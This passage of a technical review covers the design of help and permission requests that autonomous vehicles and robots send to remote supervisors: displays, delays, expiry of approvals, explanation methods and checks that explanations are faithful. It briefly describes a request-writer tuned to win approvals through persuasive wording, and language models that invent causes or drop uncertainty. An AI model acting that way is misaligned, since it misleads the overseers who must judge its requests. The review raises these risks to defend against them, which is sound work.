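| Sensor quality | 0.67 | not in the mock-up |
| Explanation | 0.50 | not in the mock-up |

The low scores for confidence, sensor quality and explanation are weak evidence for leaving these elements out. The scores come from four people, who were asked whether each element should be on the screen permanently. The researchers excluded temporary warnings, so an expert could reject a permanent sensor-quality gauge and still want an alert when a camera fails.

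Timing seems to matter too. The five experts on remote driving rated the confidence score 1.20 and the explanation 1.40 for the moment the vehicle hands over to a person, but only 0.40 and 0.60 once the person was driving. An exception request resembles that handover because in both cases a person joins a scene they know nothing about. Based on these ratings, it may be better to show reasons and confidence when the request arrives and remove them later.

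The participants were not interested in delay because it could not affect anything they did. They were clicking through photographs, with no vehicle or network involved.

### Two very different workplaces

Schrank and colleagues tested a much larger display, a workstation with seven screens. Three showed video from the vehicle. Three below them showed its technical state, the list of requests and a map, and the seventh was a touchscreen for sending instructions. All 34 participants had the kind of engineering qualification that German law requires of a technical supervisor.

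A request appeared in the list with the vehicle's number, its position and the problem. The participant clicked to accept it, then clicked again to open the details, the live video and the map. In the puddle scenario, a dialogue then showed the question "Can vehicle proceed?" and the participant chose "Yes, allow further travel". A window then opened for checking the preconditions. In the other two scenarios, the participant set waypoints around a parked vehicle or picked a new route past a closed road.

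In some trials the participants also listened to a series of digits and said whether each one matched the digit one or two places earlier, to simulate other work a supervisor might have. They accepted the puddle request after 6 to 7 seconds on average, with or without the digits, and took a further 29 to 34 seconds to clear the vehicle. Setting waypoints took 47 to 54 seconds. With the harder digit task, their self-rated situation awareness in the puddle scenario fell from 7.8 to 5.9, on a scale from −5 to 13.

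The researchers concluded that participants had enough situation awareness and resolved the scenarios quickly. The speed is well documented, but participants estimated their own awareness. The published steps for the puddle scenario list "Yes" as the only answer to the question, and it was always correct. Someone who clicked "Yes" without looking at the video would have counted as a very fast success, so the study cannot show whether the display prevents false approvals.

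Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, by contrast, showed everything on one 27-inch monitor. Simulated vehicles approached roadworks that they could not handle or were not allowed to enter alone, and 23 people with no experience of remote control guided them through, watching from above. Participants chose one of the paths that the vehicle proposed, clicked waypoints or drew a line with the mouse. They had two minutes to deal with one to four simultaneous requests.

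| Average result | Choosing a path | Clicking waypoints | Drawing a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 (higher is better) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Workload, on a 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |

Participants also preferred choosing a path, and kept the vehicles closest to the middle of a lane when they did so. They found this method the most satisfying of the three. The paper's abstract reports lower satisfaction with it, but lower scores on that scale meant greater satisfaction. The simulation assumed that at least one proposed path would work, so the result shows that people like choosing from good suggestions, but not how often they would notice a bad one.

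The researchers tracked where participants looked. With a single request, participants looked almost entirely at the main view. They paid almost no attention to the panel below it, which gave the vehicle's speed and the reason for the request. The reason was always roadworks, so they didn't need to reread it. Even so, the result is a warning against putting an important reason in a corner of the screen. A short label attached to the object in question would be harder to miss.

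### Too much information

Four of the 36 people in Wolf and Diermeyer's study complained that the mock-up showed too much for the task. Colley and colleagues found similar complaints in an earlier evaluation of a seven-screen prototype, on which Schrank and colleagues had modelled their workplace. Some of the prototype's users had said one monitor would be enough.

Colley and colleagues responded by leaving out overview maps and technical details, which their roadworks scenario did not require. Wolf and Diermeyer compared two versions of a mock-up display, one that looked the same throughout the task and one that showed fewer elements while the vehicle was driving itself. With the second version, the average task time fell from 77 to 65 seconds and the usability score rose from 68.5 to 76.6 out of 100. However, everyone used the unchanging version first and then repeated the same scenario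 with the other, so practice could account for much of the gain. Twelve of the 36 participants said they saw no difference between the versions.

A simpler screen can still be hard to understand. Participants in the roadworks study asked for ways to reverse and to jump to the end of the path, although the program already had both. The seven-screen workplace still scored a respectable 76 out of 100 for usability. The number of screens may matter less than whether people can find the information they need for the current decision.

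For exception requests, the display should at minimum always show the raw view of the place in question, the planned path and the age of the picture. Sensor faults can appear when they occur, and details such as battery level can be shown at the press of a button. Three of Wolf and Diermeyer's participants wanted to arrange the display themselves. That seems reasonable for maps and vehicle data, but a supervisor should not be able to hide a fault warning or the age of the picture.

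### Showing uncertainty without false precision

The simplest way to show confidence is to print the software's score next to the object, for example "van, 87.3%". The decimal place overstates how precisely anyone knows the software's accuracy. If the developers checked 100 past cases with about this score and the software was right in 87, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 79% and 92%. As with conformal prediction, this rate applies only if the past cases resemble the present one, which they often won't when a robot asks for help.

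A rounded figure based on checked results, such as "right in about 9 out of 10 similar cases", is more honest. If no comparable cases exist, the display should show that no reliable estimate is available, because any number would be a guess.

The supervisor often needs to know what is uncertain about a detection more than how uncertain it is. The software may have detected an object without classifying it, or classified it without locating it precisely. The display can show uncertain position with a wide, soft outline instead of a sharp box, and uncertain identity by naming the possibilities, as in "parked van or van waiting in a queue". That label prompts the supervisor to look for a driver or brake lights, which a percentage would not do. Naming the possibilities also suits the lists that conformal prediction produces.

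Many displays use green for high confidence, but a supervisor can mistake a green path for a recommendation to approve. The software may be very confident about where the lane is but have no basis for judging whether the car should enter it.

### What to send first when the link is poor

A weak connection may not carry everything the display should show. The sizes below are assumptions, as is the link speed of one megabit per second.

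| Data | Assumed size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Question, capture time, position, planned path and list of detected objects | 5 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds |
| One sharp still picture | 250 kilobytes | 2 seconds |
| Ten-second video clip | 2.5 megabytes | 20 seconds |

The small items should go first, since they tell the supervisor where the robot is, what action it is requesting and whether it has stopped safely. The still picture from the camera facing the problem comes next. If the question depends on movement, the robot can send a second still taken a few seconds later. Two pictures are enough to show whether a van has moved, and they arrive in a fifth of the time the clip takes. Live video comes last, and at this speed it would have to be small or jerky.

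In this order, the supervisor receives the robot's interpretation before any evidence against it, and may settle on an answer before the picture appears. The display can prevent this by disabling the approval button until a raw picture of the relevant place has arrived. If no picture arrives, the robot should stay in its safe fallback state.

Sometimes the robot and the supervisor have no continuous link. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for groups of robots that explore caves and tunnels, where radio works only at short range. The robots meet in pairs to exchange maps and requests, and at least one has to return to the operator within a time the operator sets. A request can therefore be minutes old when it arrives. Once the operator knows about it, some of the robots form a chain to relay live video and commands, which must hold until the operator has finished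 helping.

This division of work is useful well beyond caves. The supervisor can rely on a delayed message to learn that a passage is blocked, because rubble rarely moves, but needs a live connection to make decisions about anything that moves.

### How fast evidence goes out of date

Even with a good connection, the scene can change between the time the picture is taken and the time the robot acts. Suppose the supervisor studies the picture for 8 seconds, and sending the picture and the answer takes 0.5 seconds in total. The robot then acts on evidence that is 8.5 seconds old. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 12 metres, and a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second covers about 114. Someone who was safely on the pavement in the picture could now be in front of the robot.

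The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected delay figures from five of the seven companies it questioned, while Aurora and Tesla gave none. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to supervisor and 80 milliseconds back. For the other companies, the table's round-trip estimate is twice the one-way figure.

| Source of delay | Seconds | Pedestrian moves | Car moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, average | 0.20–0.28 | 0.3–0.4 m | 2.7–3.8 m |
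| Waymo, supervisors in the US, average | 0.30 | 0.4 m | 4.0 m |
| Motional | 0.38 | 0.5 m | 5.1 m |
| Nuro | 0.40 | 0.6 m | 5.4 m |
| Waymo, supervisors overseas, average | 0.50 | 0.7 m | 6.7 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 0.67 | 0.9 m | 8.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 1.00 | 1.4 m | 13.4 m |
| Supervisor's review, assumed | 8.00 | 11.2 m | 107.2 m |

The senator's office treats the differences between companies as a safety concern, and criticises Waymo for the longer delay to its overseas supervisors. It also notes that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous, although research suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In this example, the car travels an extra 2.7 metres because of the longer overseas delay and 107 metres during the review, so the supervisor's location adds much less delay than the time they take to decide.

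The delay could also be longer than eight seconds. Participants in the seven-screen study needed about half a minute to clear a vehicle past a puddle, though this included several clicks. A car covers around 400 metres in half a minute.

Live video reduces the problem because the supervisor keeps seeing new images until they answer, but nobody can watch every part of the scene at once. If a supervisor checks the oncoming lane in the first two seconds, watches the parked van for the next six and then approves, their view of the lane is six seconds old, plus the transmission delay.

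### Expiry times and a fresh check

An answer should therefore expire after a time that depends on what could enter the robot's path. Suppose the car needs 6 seconds to pass the van, and the picture shows the oncoming lane empty for 150 metres beyond the point where the car would return to its own lane. A vehicle just out of view, approaching at 13.4 metres per second, would reach that point in 11.2 seconds. The car must be back in its own lane by then, so it must start within 11.2 − 6 = 5.2 seconds of when the camera took the picture. After 8.5 seconds, the approval is too old to establish that the car can pass safely, even though the supervisor read the picture correctly.

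Other parts of the same approval stay valid longer. The van is probably still parked a minute later, and the reason for crossing the solid line still holds. The supervisor can decide these parts, and the on-board system can check for oncoming traffic as the vehicle pulls out, just as Waymo's cars keep using their own sensor data after they receive an answer.

The expiry clock has to start when the camera takes the picture. If it started when the answer reached the robot, an answer delayed a minute by a network fault would look new. The robot can timestamp each picture with its own clock, and the supervisor's software can return that timestamp with the answer. The robot then compares the timestamp with the current time on its own clock, so the two systems' clocks need not be synchronised.

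Before the robot moves, its on-board system should confirm that the supervisor's answer is for the current request and has not expired, that the planned path is the one the supervisor approved, and that no relevant object has appeared or moved since the picture was taken. If any check fails, the robot stays where it is and sends a new request with new pictures. If requests keep expiring, the scene is changing faster than a supervisor can assess it, and the robot should wait for the traffic to clear or take another route.

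Where the software could not establish a fact by itself, as with the school bus in Austin, only the supervisor can notice if that fact changes. The experts in Wolf and Diermeyer's study expected supervisors to keep monitoring the vehicle after confirming a path. A supervisor who is still watching could withdraw the approval if the scene changes, but this also takes time, because the supervisor has to react and another message has to cross the network. Withdrawing approval works for a robot that starts slowly and can stop halfway, but much less well for a car already in the oncoming lane.

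### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will legally require some remote supervision of machines off the road (Annex III, section 3.2.4). According to a white paper by HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, autonomous mobile machinery must allow a supervisor to receive information about the machine remotely. A driverless forklift would be an example of such machinery.

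The white paper describes this supervisory function as a way to stop a machine safely from a distance. Letting a forklift leave its approved route is a broader power than stopping it, so a manufacturer that plans to use exception requests should check in the legal text which actions the function may include. The regulation also requires the machine's control system to be able to carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor orders an action. This supports the case for a fresh check, since the machine must still detect a person in its way after a remote approval.

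The regulation does not apply until 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until then. The original text gave 14 January 2027, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed to 20 January. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, which also gives 20 January, a further amendment in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 is meant to make the rules fit better with the EU's AI Act.

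## Saying why the robot asked

A supervisor who sees a van blocking the road may still not know why the car behind it has stopped. The car might need to cross a solid line to get past, or its software might have failed to classify the van. The supervisor has to check different things in each case, so the request needs to include a reason as well as pictures.

Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the van takes up 2.1 metres, leaving 1.4. The car needs 2.5 metres including its safety margins, so its path would extend 1.1 metres over the solid centre line. Designers can turn these facts into a reason in several ways, and each can fail in a different way.

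### Reporting the rule or monitor

The most direct explanation is a trace, a record of whatever triggered the request. The trigger may be a rule or a monitor, which is software that compares a measurement with a limit. The on-board system saves the name of the rule or monitor, the measurement, the limit and the time. A template then turns the record into a sentence, such as "Path crosses solid line by 1.1 m, crossing needs permission".

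A trace is easy to produce and stays close to the cause of the request, because the same event produces both the request and the reason. But the measurement behind it may be wrong. If the software mistakes a strip of fresh tar for a line, the trace correctly shows which rule triggered the request, even though that rule does not apply.

Several monitors can also trigger almost together. Dirt on a camera may lower the software's confidence, so the planner drops its path and the lack of progress triggers another monitor. A supervisor who reads "no progress for 12 seconds" will look for an obstacle rather than check the lens. The system can report the earliest event in the chain if the designers have recorded which monitors depend on which.

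A robot that runs on learned software can report less about why it asked. A message such as "Confidence 0.41, limit 0.50" may be accurate, but the supervisor can't tell from it what was confusing about the scene. Requests from the exploring robot that Jiang and colleagues trained are even harder to explain, because no rule triggered them.

A robot that keeps track of its own task can give the supervisor a more useful explanation than a bare error code. *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, by Thierauf, Law and colleagues, describes an architecture that assesses the robot's performance, identifies failures during a task and communicates them to people. A warehouse arm built this way could report that its grip failed after it had found the parcel.

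### Contrasts and counterfactuals

A trace shows why the car stopped, but the supervisor may want to know why the car proposes to pass the van instead of waiting. Many planners add up penalties for each possible action and choose the action with the lowest total, so software can explain the choice by subtracting one action's penalties from the other's. The penalties here are invented.

| Cost | Pass | Wait |
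|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1 | 9 |
| Breaking the lane rule | 4 | 0 |
| Collision risk | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 10 |

Passing saves 8 units of delay by avoiding a long wait, but it adds 5 units of other penalties because it breaks the lane rule and slightly raises the risk of a collision.

The totals depend on how heavily the designers weighted delay. If they had set the cost of waiting at 4 instead of 9, waiting would have had the lower total, 5 against 7. The differences themselves (time saved, rule broken, risk added) are more useful to a supervisor than a statement that passing has the lower cost. Some planners are a single neural network with no separate costs to subtract.

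A contrast also covers only the alternative that the designers thought of, and the supervisor might be wondering about another, such as why the car does not turn round. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would ask household robots, and sorted them into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. Most research on explainable robots deals only with why-questions. Trained supervisors will have different questions from people at home, but they too need to know things that why-questions don't cover, such as what the car will do if they refuse.

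A counterfactual describes a change that would have made the request unnecessary. To find one, software changes a fact about the scene, reruns the decision and checks whether the car would carry on without asking. In the van case, at least three changes would work: a dashed line instead of the solid one, a van parked 1.1 metres further over, or no van.

These explanations are all true, but some are more useful than others. Mentioning the dashed line lets the supervisor know which fact to check on the video, and mentioning the missing van suggests that waiting might solve the problem. Mentioning that the van could have parked 1.1 metres further over is less useful, because that would probably put it on the pavement.

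A program that looks for the smallest numerical change may produce a less helpful explanation, such as "confidence 0.09 higher". When the input is a camera image, the smallest change can be scattered pixel alterations that nobody could see. Designers therefore have to limit the search to changes that could happen on a real street. Even then, a counterfactual describes how the software would have behaved, so it can mislead the supervisor about the road if the software has misjudged the width of the gap.

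### Highlighted image regions

When the uncertainty comes from image recognition, the robot can mark the parts of the picture that influenced the result. One method covers a small patch of the picture with grey, runs the software again and records how far the score for that result falls. It repeats this for every patch, then colours the picture to show how much each patch mattered. Other methods calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which takes much less computing.

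Suppose the software gives a score of 0.62 to "school bus with its stop arm out". Covering the arm lowers the score to 0.20, while covering a shop sign lowers it only to 0.60, so the arm appears bright and the sign does not. If the sign were the brightest region, the supervisor would have good reason to distrust the result.

The highlight shows where the software found its evidence, but not how it interpreted that evidence. A bright patch over the stop arm could mean the software concluded either that the arm is out or that it is folded.

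Covering one patch at a time can also miss evidence. If the flashing lights and the stop arm would each be enough to identify an active bus, covering either one barely changes the score, so neither is highlighted even though both matter. The grey patch also makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, which may itself change the score. A highlight cannot show a traffic rule or the width of the car, so for the van it would add little to the trace. The section "Checking that the explanation is accurate" covers tests of whether highlights and other reasons match the real cause.

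### Text from a language model

Language models can turn any of these records into fluent sentences. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) includes a group of systems in which robots generate language to explain or validate their decisions to people. For exception requests, the model's input matters a great deal.

A model that receives the trace has to rephrase it. It can shorten a list of measurements or adapt the wording for a new supervisor. But it may also add a cause that is not in the trace, such as the van having "broken down", or omit the uncertainty because the sentence reads better without it.

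A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, can write a reason from the camera image alone, but it then has no more information about the cause of the request than a passer-by would. In the earlier example of the car that stopped for a sheet of plastic, the model might well give the nearby cones as the cause. Such text can describe the scene well, but the display should label it as a description and take the cause from the trace.

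A cautious design fills fixed fields from the trace and lets the model write only the words that join them. Software can then check that every object and number in the sentence also appears in the trace. If any are missing, it can use the plain template instead. This check catches invented objects and measurements more easily than an invented connection between two real ones.

There is little evidence yet about how well people act on such text. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) cite existing systems that use vision-language models to recover from failures and to describe a robot's experiences. They propose using their benchmark to test these systems' help requests on human listeners.

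### Three levels of transparency

Designers need to decide how much to include in the reason, whatever method produces it. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a widely used framework, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. Its three levels follow the three parts of situation awareness.

| Level | What the robot should convey | Request to pass the van |
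|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing: its state, goal and intended action | Stopped behind a van, proposes to cross the solid line and pass |
| 2 | Why: its reasoning and the limits on its actions | Van stationary for 40 seconds, 1.4 metres of lane left, 2.5 needed |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain that is | Back in lane after about 6 seconds, van may be queuing, area in front of it hidden |

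The levels are useful for finding gaps in a request. "Solid line, permission needed to pass" covers the first level and part of the second, but leaves out how the manoeuvre might turn out. If a request gives only a prediction, such as "87% chance of success", the supervisor can't tell which manoeuvre the figure refers to or what it is based on.

Chen and colleagues designed the model for people working with automated agents in general. An explanation can cover all three of its levels for passing the van without including what happens if the supervisor refuses. An authorisation request needs to describe what happens after either decision, because the supervisor has to choose between them.

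### Choosing words by predicting the listener

A request can contain the right facts and still leave the reader unsure which object or action it refers to. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) addressed this by having the robot predict how a person would interpret each possible wording. The robot starts with the action it needs and searches for the words most likely to get a person to do it. This is the inverse of language understanding, which usually goes from words to meaning.

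Call the needed action a\*, the wording r and the robot's model of the scene M. The robot chooses the r with the highest value of

P(a\* | r, M) = (sum of fit over the interpretations that lead to a\*) ÷ (sum of fit over all interpretations)

An interpretation matches the words to particular objects and an action. Its fit is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the words describe that match. The robot estimates the fit with a model trained on people's requests. The formula treats all interpretations as equally likely before the listener hears the words.

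The robots in the study assembled furniture. Suppose one needs the white table leg that is on a black table, and two other white legs are elsewhere. The fits below are invented.

| Wording | Fit to the needed leg | Fit to each of the other two | Chance of getting the needed leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 ÷ 2.7 = 33% |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 ÷ 1.0 = 80% |

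A robot that considered only how well each request describes the needed leg would choose the shorter one, because 0.9 is higher than 0.8. Dividing by the sum over all interpretations penalises wording that describes the other legs just as well.

Tellex and colleagues first tested the method online. People saw a picture of a scene with a request and tried to pick the video that showed the matching action. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

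| Source of the wording | Correct action chosen |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed templates | 47% |
| Generated, without a model of the listener | 52% |
| Generated, with a model of the listener | 64% |
| Written by hand and refined in trials | 94% |

Modelling the listener clearly helped, but requests written by people did far better. Many of the remaining errors came from vague prepositions, such as when people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it. A company whose vehicles ask mostly about a few dozen familiar situations could have people write and test the wording for each, and use generated text for the rest.

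In a second experiment, 16 people worked on their own assembly task and helped a team of robots when asked. Half of them heard only "Please help me" and the others heard generated requests. Generated requests raised the share of interventions without an error from 57% to 78%. They also raised the share that eventually succeeded from 70% to 80%, but this difference was not statistically significant, probably because people could try several things within the 60 seconds allowed. A supervisor who approves a manoeuvre rarely gets a second try, so the error-free rate is more relevant to exception requests.

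A robot's request can be vague even when it isn't spoken. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), a street robot needed someone to press the button at a crossing. Nine participants readily understood from its sad face that it needed help but were unsure what kind. A flashing "assistance required" message on a supervisor's screen has the same weakness.

Inverse semantics needs one change before it can be used for permission requests. Tellex and colleagues' robots needed a person to take a particular action, and they chose the wording most likely to produce it. If a car applied the same formula with "approve" as the needed action, it would learn to write persuasive requests. The car should instead choose the wording most likely to lead the supervisor to the correct answer, whether that is to approve or refuse.

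Suppose 80% of a car's requests deserve approval, and the designers are comparing two wordings with these invented approval rates.

| Wording | Approved when approval is right | Approved when refusal is right | All approvals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lane blocked, safe gap available. Pass?" | 95% | 40% | 84% | 88% |
| "Lane blocked, area in front of van hidden. Pass?" | 90% | 10% | 74% | 90% |

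A car would choose the first wording if it maximised approvals and the second if it maximised correct answers. The two wordings differ by only two points in correct answers, but the first produces four times as many false approvals. If a false approval is more harmful than a false refusal, as it usually is when the car can wait safely, the designers should give it more weight.

### What to add to a question

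Researchers have also tested which facts a robot should include in its question. In *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) studied robots that question people who may not understand the robot's situation, and distinguished four kinds of supporting information: the context around the robot, the robot's own prediction of the answer, its uncertainty about that prediction, and feedback about the sensors it used.

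They compared combinations of these in two experiments in which a hidden person controlled the robot. In one, a toy robot asked about the shapes of blocks, and in the other, a mobile robot asked where it was. The same combination led to the most accurate answers in both experiments. It also did better than the one experts in human–robot interaction had predicted would work best.

Experienced designers guessed that last result wrong, which is a good reason to test wording on people before using it. The other results may not fully apply to supervisors. The people in these experiments were not monitoring the robot, so they resemble a supervisor who has not been watching the scene before the request arrives, but a trained supervisor already knows how the robot's sensors work. Including the robot's own prediction could also encourage automation bias when the prediction is wrong, a risk discussed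 in "Testing whether supervisors make better decisions".

A question about the van that included all four would give the context (the street and the lane), the prediction ("parked"), the uncertainty (a 20% chance of a queue), and the sensors (the front camera and lidar). The bare question "Is the van parked?" gives none of this. A supervisor who knows that the prediction relies on the front camera can check a side view for evidence the software may not have used.

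Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied explanations meant to improve the help people give a robot after a fault. Their earlier paper, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), concerned failures that occur while a machine carries out a plan and that a non-expert must help fix. Explanations that gave the context of the failure led people to the right recovery more often than the baseline or explanations that only described the action.

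If a warehouse arm reports only "Could not lift parcel", a person might tell it to grip harder. Adding "because another parcel is lying on it" suggests moving the other parcel first. A car that reports "cannot continue in lane" also gives the failed action without the reason.

According to Hunt and colleagues, a robot gets better results by asking about the specific ambiguity than by asking the person to rephrase an instruction. A delivery robot told to wait "by the entrance" of a building with two doors should ask "North door or south door?" rather than say "Please repeat the instruction".

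*Phrasing Questions* (2009), a paper about robots that learn by asking, builds each question around a core of the facts and beliefs that led to it, the question itself and the content that would resolve it. The wording should make clear why the robot is asking and help the person give an answer the robot can use. For example, a car that can act only on "left lane" or "right lane" should not ask an open question about the cones.

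### What the listener does not know

How much a request has to explain depends on who reads it. Ekpo and colleagues measured this with a browser game in which 62 people wrote help requests for a robot and 178 others tried to carry them out. The tasks were to drive a robot to a hidden goal, connect two robot parts, fetch an object from a building, or find a room and make a repair there. The people carrying out the requests could not ask the writers anything.

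"Expert" listeners saw reference information on the screen, such as the control keys or the names of the parts, while "novice" listeners did the same tasks without it. The labels refer only to this difference, and the two groups rated their own familiarity with robots similarly.

Experts and novices both attempted 321 of the requests. Experts succeeded with 77% and novices with 60%, although the wording was identical. The writers knew what information their readers might lack, so telling someone to allow for it was not enough. Most of the statistical checks supported the experts' advantage, but a comparison of each listener's overall success rate fell just short of significance.

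Connecting parts produced the largest gap. The parts had invented names such as "Vornak", which only the experts could see.

| What the request used | Number of requests | Experts succeeded | Novices succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part names only | 19 | 89% | 7% |
| Names and visible features | 43 | 94% | 58% |
| Visible features only | 43 | 86% | 69% |

Novices were far more successful when the writer gave a part's colour or shape as well as its name, and experts did no worse. But the writers chose their own wording, so part of the difference may be due to better writers being the ones who described the parts.

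When listeners had to fetch an object, the gap was small and not statistically significant. They could learn the name of a room by entering it, which made up for some of what the request left out. The researchers concluded that a request should prioritise information the listener cannot easily get during the task.

This is a useful test for exception requests, although the game involved carrying out tasks rather than authorising them. The video shows a supervisor that the van is white and has its doors closed. It does not show how much room the car needs, which rule stopped it, how long the van had been there before the request or what the software will do after a "No", so the request should use its space for those facts. Internal names for rules and sensors are the car's equivalent of "Vornak", so the request should say "front left camera" instead of giving a part number.

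Ekpo and colleagues also had three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) each write one request per scene for eight scenes. Seventy people then acted on the 24 requests. Experts succeeded in 74% of attempts and novices in 58%.

| Model that wrote the request | Experts succeeded | Novices succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77% | 51% |
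| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71% | 64% |

Novices did better with the models' requests than with human-written ones in all four tasks, but the researchers ran the two studies separately, so differences between the participants may account for this. The ranking of the models means little because each model wrote only one request per scene. A more solid finding is that fluent models left a gap of 16 points, about as large as the human writers did.

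The same team used the idea of inverse semantics to have software choose one human-written request per scene. When the software chose requests for the task information they contained, experts succeeded 88% of the time and novices 25%. When it used a general model of listener success, both groups succeeded 63% of the time. These figures come from only eight scenes, but they show how a single model of an average listener can help novices while making things worse for experts.

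A remote operations centre knows who its supervisors are and what training they have had, so it can more easily suit its explanations to them. Waymo already matches each question to someone trained for that type. A company could use short technical wording for trained supervisors and a fuller version for new staff or for a member of the public standing next to a delivery robot. It would have to test each version on the people who will read it.

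### A vague request and a complete one

Here is a vague version of the request about the van, with "Yes" and "No" buttons below it:

> Obstacle ahead. Proceed?

The supervisor has to work out which obstacle the request refers to and whether "proceed" means passing the van or moving up slowly behind it. The request leaves out the solid line. Answering "no" could make the car wait, reverse or ask again in five seconds.

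The complete version uses the measurements from the start of the example. The software estimates an 80% chance that such vans are parked, and this version assumes that the developers have checked that estimate against similar past cases.

| Part of the request | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Observation | White van stationary in this lane for 40 seconds. No brake lights or indicators detected. |
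| Rule at stake | Solid centre line, crossing needs permission. Lane has 1.4 m free, car needs 2.5 m. |
| Proposed action | Cross the line by up to 1.1 m, pass the van and return to the lane. Takes about 6 seconds. |
| Unsure of | Van may be queuing (about 2 in 10 similar cases). Area in front of it is hidden. |
| If you approve | Car pulls out once its sensors show the oncoming lane is clear. Approval covers this van only and expires 60 seconds after the picture's time stamp. |
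| If you refuse | Car stays stopped with hazard lights on. It asks again if the van is still there in 2 minutes. |
| If you can't tell | Car stays stopped and a second supervisor receives the request. |
| If nobody answers in 60 seconds | Car stays stopped and the request goes to another supervisor. |

The software can fill in the observation, the rule and the measurements from the trace, and the uncertainty from the perception output. The last four rows describe fixed behaviour, so engineers can write them once and check that the car behaves as described.

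Silence never counts as permission in this design. The car also needs a limit on how long it may stand in a live lane. When it reaches that limit, the operations centre either sends someone to move it or closes the lane.

Stating what the robot will do after each answer matters even more when its question is factual. With the school bus in Austin, a line such as "If you answer No, the car will drive past the bus" would have made clear that answering No also gave the car permission to pass, though it might not have changed the answer.

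The complete request has a cost, however. It runs to well over 100 words, which takes about half a minute to read at an ordinary pace, and the supervisor should be spending that time on the video. Most of it does not need reading every time. The consequences can sit on the buttons, as in "Approve: pass when clear" and "Refuse: wait 2 minutes", where supervisors will soon know them by heart. What changes from one request to the next then fits in a few lines beside the picture:

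> Van stationary 40 s. Cross solid line to pass?
> May be queuing. Area in front hidden.

The full version can open with one click, but the short version has to include the uncertainty, because a supervisor in a hurry will not open the full one to look for reasons to refuse.

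## Checking that the explanation is accurate

The complete request about the parked van gives a cause, some measurements and a proposed manoeuvre. Any of these can be wrong even if the wording is clear, and a check that finds a fault in one can easily miss faults in the others.

| Question | How the van request could fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Is the perception output true of the world? | The line is really tar | Compare the output with labelled recordings or a second sensor |
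| Did the stated reason cause the request? | A dirty lens caused it | Replay the scene without the van and see whether the request disappears |
| Does the robot do what it proposed? | The car crosses the line by 1.8 metres, not 1.1 | Compare the proposed path with the driven one |

An explanation can be faithful to the robot's reasoning and still give the supervisor false information. For example, the robot may correctly report that it based its request on a line it detected, when the "line" is actually tar.

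Researchers use "faithfulness" for more than one of these questions. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a faithfulness gap as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements, which belongs in the last row of the table. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses the word only for whether the reasoning reflects the process that produced the action, and treats whether the reasoning helps the robot do its task as a separate question. A buyer who reads that a robot's explanations are "faithful" should ask which test the company ran.

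### Comparing the perception output with the world

Developers usually start with recordings in which people have marked every vehicle, person, line and sign. They run the software on these recordings and count how often it missed, mislabelled or mismeasured something, or detected something that wasn't there.

The recordings have to come from scenes in which the robot asked for help, because those are the hard ones. Suppose the software makes errors in 100 of 10,000 scenes, an error rate of 1%. If the robot asked for help in 200 of those scenes and the software made errors in 40 of them, the supervisor faces an error rate of 20%.

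Labels can be wrong too. A person who labels camera images may miss a cyclist because of the same glare that hid the cyclist from the software. A second sensor helps if the software did not use it to reach the conclusion under test. For example, a lidar measurement of the gap beside the van is a good check on a width that the software estimated from video alone.

Later parts of a recording can also settle what was uncertain earlier. Once the car has passed the van, its cameras show the space the van was hiding, and a labeller can go back and mark whether someone was standing there. This works mostly for requests the supervisor approved. After a refusal, the car stays where it is and may never see behind the van, so developers need another source for those cases, such as a roadside camera.

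If 300 checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, because the chance of finding no errors at that rate would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A fleet that sends 5,000 requests a day could therefore still send about 50 with errors in them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error. The checks must also be independent and typical of real requests. Frames of the same van are not independent, so checking 300 of them provides much less evidence than 300 separate checks.

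### Replaying the scene without the stated cause

To test whether a stated reason caused a request, developers can replay the recording with that reason removed. They first replay it unedited to confirm that the software sends the same request again, since the test can't use a request that varies between identical replays. Then they remove the van from the pictures and run the software again.

They also need a control in which they remove something irrelevant from the same recording, because any edit disturbs the picture, and that alone may change a borderline decision. Here is an example with assumed data from 200 requests.

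| What the developers removed | Requests that disappeared | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The stated cause | 150 | 75% |
| A random region of similar size | 30 | 15% |

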